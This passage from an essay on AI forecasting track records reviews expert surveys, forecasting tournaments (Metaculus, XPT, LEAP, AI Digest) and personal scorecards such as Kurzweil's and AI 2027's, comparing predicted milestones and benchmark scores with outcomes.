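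The theorem milestone is less clear because it requires a machine to come up with both the theorems and the proofs, routinely and autonomously. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are strong evidence of routine proving. They came after the ten-year date but within the extra year. However, people had posed the most famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so a strict scorer could leave the milestone open.

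In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with a human world record of about 57 minutes. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it. The robot did not race the world's best runners over 5 km, but the milestone requires only that a lab could build a robot that would win.

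Progress on folding laundry has been slower. Since 2024, companies such as Physical Intelligence have shown robots folding clothes from a crumpled pile. The milestone requires the speed of a typical shop employee, but the robots in the 2024 and 2025 demonstrations were slower than a practiced person.

The researchers' best-known miss is *Angry Birds*, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. They rated it the most likely of the 32 milestones, but neither Levermore nor Alexander could credit a machine with beating the best players by 2023, and no later win is widely known. The miss may reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of the game. A lab that can build a model to solve famous mathematical problems might well be able to master *Angry Birds* within a year, which would satisfy the survey's definition, but few large labs have a reason to try. A scorer who waits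 for a public win will therefore treat tasks that labs have neglected as if they were hard.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players of the computer game *StarCraft II* in 2018, but it received data directly from the game, while the survey milestone requires a system that plays from video of the screen. Researchers had given that milestone a 70% chance of being met by 2026.

Whether AI has reached the chart-song milestone depends on what "good enough" means. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so this doesn't show that the song could have reached the national Top 40. The bestseller milestone is similarly ambiguous. Readers had trouble identifying AI translations of novels, but they were judging the prose, not an AI's ability to invent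 a story that hundreds of thousands of people would buy.

If the six milestones marked as met or probably met count as successes and the other four as failures, the ten-year probabilities have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The two mathematical milestones and *Angry Birds* account for more than half of the total penalty. The score falls to 0.36 if the mathematical milestones don't count. It rises to 0.50 if they do count and the chart song is also treated as a success.

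The forecasts look better across all 32 milestones. Their ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 expected successes. Alexander had counted 11 by 2023, and the Putnam, translation and the race bring the total to at least 14. A full regrading might add others, such as reading a text aloud like a voice actor. The researchers were therefore close on the number of milestones AI would reach in ten years, though perhaps slightly too skeptical, but they were often wrong about which ones.

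### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022, putting almost identical questions to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Only about 6% of the respondents had also taken part in 2016.

The 2022 respondents expected AI to take years to do several things it could already do. They expected it to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but Alexander's judges accepted that a program called Pluribus had met it in 2019 by beating top professionals. The respondents also expected AI to write readable Python code for simple algorithms in 2025, though Alexander dates that to 2021.

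One possible excuse is that respondents assumed nobody would ask about something already done, so they read the questions as harder than they were. Alexander replies that this doesn't apply to five other milestones, which nobody had achieved at the time of the survey. Respondents expected those to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met all five.

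Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. The count is lopsided partly because he made it in 2023, only a year after the survey, when a milestone expected in 2027 could not yet be late. The stronger evidence is that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. If those chances had been right, eight such surprises among 32 milestones would have been very unlikely.

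The respondents also barely predicted the order in which AI would reach the milestones. They again expected *Angry Birds* to come first. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose waits that sounded reasonable, regardless of the year, as in the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They might have given three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one, and about fifty for a hard one. If everyone had given the same waits in 2022 as in 2016, every date would have moved six years later. The median change was half that, three years. This habit did little harm in 2016, when the medium tasks were about five to ten years away, but by 2022 some of them were only months away.

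The 2022 survey's mathematics forecasts look better now than they did when Alexander wrote. Its respondents moved the date for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, and a machine matched the best entrants in 2025. They also moved the date for top-journal theorems from 2066 to 2037. But they moved their date for the robot race in the wrong direction, from 2026 to 2032.

The third survey, in October 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated milestones and later for 11. The average change was only one year. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the first survey, in 2016, 15 still had later dates, despite seven years of rapid progress.

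The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' strict standard for human-level AI, changed much more. The first survey, in 2016, gave a date of 2061. The second, reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), gave 2059, which Grace's team later revised to 2060. In 2023 the date fell to 2047. Respondents had brought the most distant event 13 years closer in a little over a year, while their dates for most of the nearer events barely moved.

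The 2023 survey added a question about solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 50% chance of this by 2050. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Even if a strict scorer questions how independently the AI worked, the forecast looks about 24 years too late.

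Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as a wait of 100 million years, so these skeptics still influenced the group's forecast. Any other very long wait would have had the same effect on the results.

### "Every task" and "all occupations"

In all three surveys, Grace's team asked some respondents for the date of HLMI, which covers every task, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of machines doing all occupations by 2138, a gap of 77 years.

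Machines should become able to do every task and every occupation at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks. Both questions excluded advantages that come simply from being human, and concerned what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Yet respondents in 2016 expected even the automation of AI research, a single occupation, to come later than the automation of every task.

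The team assigned people to the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference between optimists and skeptics. Those asked about all occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would use the machines. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference.

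The gap persisted in later surveys. The table gives the even-odds dates.

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A second wording effect comes from asking for a year rather than a probability. In 2016 the typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, while the typical respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. In 2023 the two forms of the question put the even chance at 17 and 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues averaged the results from the two forms because they did not know which was more accurate.

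This effect also appears in some of the nearer forecasts, though less regularly. Respondents gave a chart song an even chance in ten years when they named a year, but only 27.5% when they gave a probability for ten years. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for a probability rather than a year gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two.

Because the answers depend so much on wording, the long-range dates are very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. The 77-year gap in 2016 was more than five times as large as the change in the HLMI date over the next seven years. It was also larger than the widest regional difference, which was 44 years. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. A writer can make AI researchers look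 optimistic by quoting the first question or skeptical by quoting the second.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no settled opinion and formed one while reading the question. Someone who has spent years improving image recognition may never have thought about when machines will replace every worker. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI "a great deal" of thought, which supports his explanation. On the other hand, the survey included people without strong views, whom a collection of published forecasts might leave out.

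Comparing surveys with the same wording is more useful, because much of the wording effect should cancel out. The dates for tasks and for occupations both moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, so AI researchers as a group became more optimistic. But nobody can yet say which of the two dates was closer. The first HLMI forecast to come due was the 2016 survey's 10% chance by 2025. HLMI did not arrive, but a correct 10% forecast would have that result nine times out of ten, so it is only weak evidence of whether the estimate was right.

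### Errors by task

In these surveys the same respondents made forecasts about many kinds of task, so the results show how errors vary by task more clearly than famous quotations do. In 2016 AI researchers were far too skeptical about mathematics and somewhat too skeptical about writing code and answering open-ended questions. They were too optimistic about folding laundry and probably about several games. By early 2023 Levermore had already noticed that AI was progressing faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

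The 2023 respondents still had the order wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Three years later, AI had solved famous problems, but there was no known AI bestseller. A computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably predict whether a novel will sell. The respondents may have overlooked this difference because they thought of mathematics as the highest form of human reasoning and of popular fiction as something a language model could imitate.

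Moravec's paradox would predict the robotics errors. Michie had already made a similar point in 1973, but emphasized practice rather than evolution. He argued that people mistake their own skill for an easy task because they have moved around and handled objects all their lives. This explanation fits laundry well, but it fits the 5 km race less well. Running along a road is more repetitive than handling crumpled shirts, which are all different, and a robot became fast enough in the year the researchers had named.

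The 2016 forecasts were too late for the Putnam and the theorems and too early for laundry and *Angry Birds*. Moving every date in the same direction would therefore have improved some forecasts and made others worse.

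## Forecasting tournaments with stated probabilities

The organizers of a forecasting tournament write the questions and the rules for settling them before anyone answers, then score participants' probabilities once the outcomes are known. Optimists and skeptics answer the same questions at about the same time, so nobody has to interpret a vague remark from decades ago or look for someone who said the opposite. Researchers who answered the AI surveys gave probabilities too, but they gained nothing by being accurate, whereas tournaments usually offer prizes or a public ranking.

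Many tournaments include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of them ranked in the top 2% in a world politics tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Superforecasters have usually expected slower AI progress than specialists have, so comparing the two groups is close to comparing skeptics with optimists, although superforecasters are not skeptics by definition.

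### Metaculus, 2019 to 2023

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews the early AI record of Metaculus, a website that collects, combines and scores public forecasts. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a series of questions, of which 34 had resolved by 2023. Their errors showed no bias toward faster or slower progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So there was little sign that forecasters were too skeptical before the boom in language models.

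Prieto's own analysis covers a later cash-prize tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. Of its 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, Prieto checked where the true value fell within the range that forecasters had considered possible. If forecasters are not biased in either direction, the true values should be spread evenly across the range.

Across all the questions, outcomes were spread evenly around the forecasts, but this hid two opposite errors. AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, though that could have been chance.

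The benchmark part of this finding is more useful than the rest. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures have much to do with AI. One tracked the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted the papers published in a six-month period, which may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

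Forecasters did not do well on these questions. They averaged 0.7 on Metaculus's logarithmic score, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. A forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than that. The forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, but two years is a short time in a dispute about human-level AI.

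### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best benchmark scores that AI would reach by June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence, which calls the forecasters superforecasters, describes the results for two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for the best high-school students.

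Forecasters expected the MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They missed by much more on MATH, where the best model had scored about 7% when researchers introduced the test in January 2021. They expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the score reached 50%, a gain about seven times as large as they had expected.

Specialists did no better. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had said that larger models alone would not bring much progress. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than the contest's, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. The contest is therefore good evidence that informed people in general were too skeptical about language models in 2021, but it doesn't show that outsiders were worse forecasters than specialists.

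Steinhardt learned from the surprise. In mid-2022 he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range, with MATH slightly below his median forecast and MMLU somewhat above it. Superforecasters in another tournament that year had the same chance to learn, but their forecasts for these benchmarks were still too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

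The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT's release.

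By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
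| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too skeptical, the superforecasters much more so. If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

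These four outcomes are weaker evidence than they look. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and two were about mathematics, so they amount to roughly one or two independent surprises. Two of the benchmarks had also been in Steinhardt's contest, so the two tournaments partly measured the same thing. Because all four outcomes happened, anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would have scored well.

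On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tons and experts 0.60 million.

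In these examples, superforecasters always expected less technological change than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' forecasts were more trustworthy on AI benchmarks, but the experts did not have better judgment in general.

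Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Participants were still far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate. These combined forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

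The trend rule is neutral between optimists and skeptics. A forecaster who followed it would have made optimistic predictions about AI benchmarks and skeptical ones about carbon capture, without needing a prior opinion on either.

Discussion may have made some forecasts worse. Both groups predicted that the computing needed to train the most expensive AI model of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence objected in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on the post who had consulted the full tournament report noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. The question won't be settled until 2030, but companies are likely to invest more than $650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, so the experts would probably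 have been more accurate if they had kept their original figures.

### Questions that resolve early

Another problem with the Olympiad result is that a question about whether an event will happen by a certain date can't settle as "no" until that date. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2040, and exactly 20 of them will happen, five by 2026. A scorer who looks only at settled questions in 2026 will find five, all "yes", and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was far too skeptical.

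*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions, using data up to August 2024. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) were scheduled to resolve after that month but already had an outcome. Including them still visibly changed how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes.

This bias works against skeptics, just as a list of missed deadlines works against optimists. A fair scorer would count a question only after its deadline, whatever the outcome, or give forecasters credit for each year the event has not happened.

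The Olympiad forecasts are the most striking pair of numbers in the table, but they deserve less weight than the others. XPT participants forecast the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, so the question had a final answer by 2025 only because AI won that year. If AI hadn't won, the question might not have been among the 38. Without it, the average probabilities are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the gap between the groups remains and both were still too skeptical.

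### What short-timeline forecasters expected of 2025

Most participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey were optimists about human-level AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter around the start of 2025. Epoch AI reports that half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less.

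The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting levels include OpenAI's o3 model where it had a score.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
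| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench. Many participants thought that companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores because they would suggest that their models were dangerous. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median of the forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high, so combining the two groups gave a nearly perfect figure.

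Forecasters who expected unusually fast progress still predicted only about half the revenue the companies reached. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which dated from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Participants were also overconfident on this question. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the answer only 58% of the time, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

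By contrast, they overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the biggest problem to be about three times what it was. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The answers to questions like these depend partly on what a company decides to report.

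Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this large between the averages would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

This hardly tested optimists against skeptics, because 90% of the participants expected HLMI by 2040. Most of the "later" group therefore meant the 2030s, which is sooner than the researchers in most surveys expected. Benchmark scores may also be the wrong test of the disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it is decades away. They differ less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores prove, so both could forecast every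 benchmark perfectly and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise for 2026, again with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Those forecasts resolve at the end of December.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP consists of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists who answer new questions every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 of them, plus 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

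The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. People disagreed more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

About a year later, on September 8, 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

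Panelists explained their answers, so their reasons can be checked as well as their numbers. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which later reports identified as Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced a solution about two months after that period ended. One skeptic cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems. Others argued that language models could not produce the necessary new ideas and that AI would need an entirely different design. The solution proved these skeptics wrong within about fifteen months.

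But some of the doubters based their forecasts on the prize rules and made no claim about what AI could do. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying publication before awarding a prize, and the mathematical community must have accepted the solution by then. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, came more than seven years after the solution.

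LEAP's own rule, as Murphy and colleagues describe it, has two steps. First, there must be credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution using AI or with substantial help from it. Without such reports, the answer is "No." Second, if people were involved, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

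The rule does not mention the award of the prize, so an early statement from the Clay institute might be enough. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, reads the rule more strictly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He takes it to require everything that the prize requires. On his reading, no solution from 2026 can count before late 2028, so the question for 2027 will resolve "No" even though AI has solved two of the problems. If the Clay institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, the question for 2030 will also resolve "No".

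Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was almost entirely due to the two-year rule. If the strict reading holds, the 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01. If an early statement counts, the scores will be 0.96 and 0.81. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the median of either group, although the 2% alone would make him look like a skeptic.

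LEAP's forecasts of AI progress are therefore easy to misread. The median of 10% for 2027 looks much too low as a forecast of what AI would achieve, but it may turn out too high as an answer to the question as worded. The forecasts for 2040 better reflect what panelists thought about AI, because the delay hardly affects them. Even for 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 30% chance of something that AI did the year after they made their forecasts.

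### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is also about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, but its rule is much stricter. The AI system has to work independently, and its proof has to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. By June 2026, the median answer from only 17 people was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet this rule, because a mathematician worked on it with the model and released it as computer code.

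Just before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, the Metaculus forecast put the solution in 2035, nine years too late. As recently as July, the forecast had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the forecast in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so people who were paying attention probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

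The forecast had moved by several years in four months, so forecasters were reacting to events, but too slowly. Claude, an AI model, did no better when asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

After the proof, forecasters quickly became more optimistic about P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, the chance of an answer before 2028 implied by a real-money betting market rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought that the 5% estimate had been too skeptical and that the new one was too optimistic. He also thought the market's 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 was too high.

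### LEAP in 2026

LEAP has published many forecasts but apparently no accuracy scores so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organizers were still looking forward to learning which panelists were most accurate.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. The research group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.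 On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the increase panelists had expected by the end of the year.

The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century, which both groups thought only 80% likely. Combining the experts' median date with that 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s. The superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than the experts about AGI. In 2025 they had also been more optimistic about drugs, expecting AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs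 in 2040, against the experts' 25%.

Some LEAP questions can't test anyone's view of AI directly. For example, LEAP will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. Another question asked which of three descriptions, of slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best fit the world in 2030. The organizers first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected. The experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", which even someone certain of moderate progress might expect. A question about AI's overall impact by 2040 will never have an official answer, because the organizers consider it inherently subjective.

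ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with people's. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in an earlier LEAP survey expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were already "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

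Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, rejects this comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have kept improving and answering newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable, because some sets of questions are easier than others and statistical corrections for this become less reliable over time. But it does not show that the models are worse. Until superforecasters and models answer the same new questions, nobody can say whether the forecast of 2028 was too late.

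### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the XPT participants who best predicted the next three years also agreed about the next 75. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The most accurate group did not hold consistently different views from the least accurate group on the risks facing humanity by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

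This was a weak test because the participants, all superforecasters or experts, differed little in accuracy, which makes any link between accuracy and long-run forecasts hard to detect. Few of the 38 questions were about AI. The long-run forecasts concerned catastrophes, and a person can expect human-level AI soon and still think it will be safe. The result is a good reason not to cite someone's benchmark forecasts as proof that their views on 2100 are right, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

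In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that would separate the two sides sooner. It brought together 22 people whom it describes as "concerned" or "skeptical" about the danger from AI, not about its timing. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events due by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

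*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record on AGI itself. It also acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to extend methods based on track records to questions decades away.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts' Brier score will be better by 0.15, which would be strong evidence for the more optimistic group. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.008, because both groups thought it unlikely. A "no" would distinguish even less between skeptics, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 and someone who never expects it would both have given a probability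 close to zero.

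## Personal scorecards and public bets

Unlike people in a tournament, a forecaster who keeps a personal scorecard usually picks, words and grades the claims. Two optimistic records are detailed enough to check, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are on the skeptical side.

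### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later decades. He based his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of it to build the next.

Kurzweil graded his forecasts for 2009 twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that in early 2010 he called 89 of 108 forecasts entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 forecasts and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The combined share of entirely and essentially correct forecasts fell to 86%. He used "essentially correct" for forecasts that would come true within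 a few years, which he thought fair because the book gave dates by decade.

Other graders were much harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale. Of the grades from nine volunteers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because a random guess about life ten years ahead would rarely be right. But nobody had graded another forecaster's 1999 claims in the same way.

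Two of the disputed forecasts were about technologies that existed by the end of 2009 but were not yet common. Kurzweil had written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and graded this correct because manufacturers already stacked circuits in image sensors and some other parts. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, called such chips a niche product. He cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, only by 2015. Kurzweil had also forecast that people would commonly use software to translate phone calls, and defended this by pointing to phone apps released late in 2009.

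The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements and judged about a quarter true or weakly true and half plainly false. The five statements that every volunteer marked false all concerned virtual reality and similar technology, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The best-graded statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

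*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, rather than counting correct predictions. On 15 numerical predictions, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

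The numerical errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

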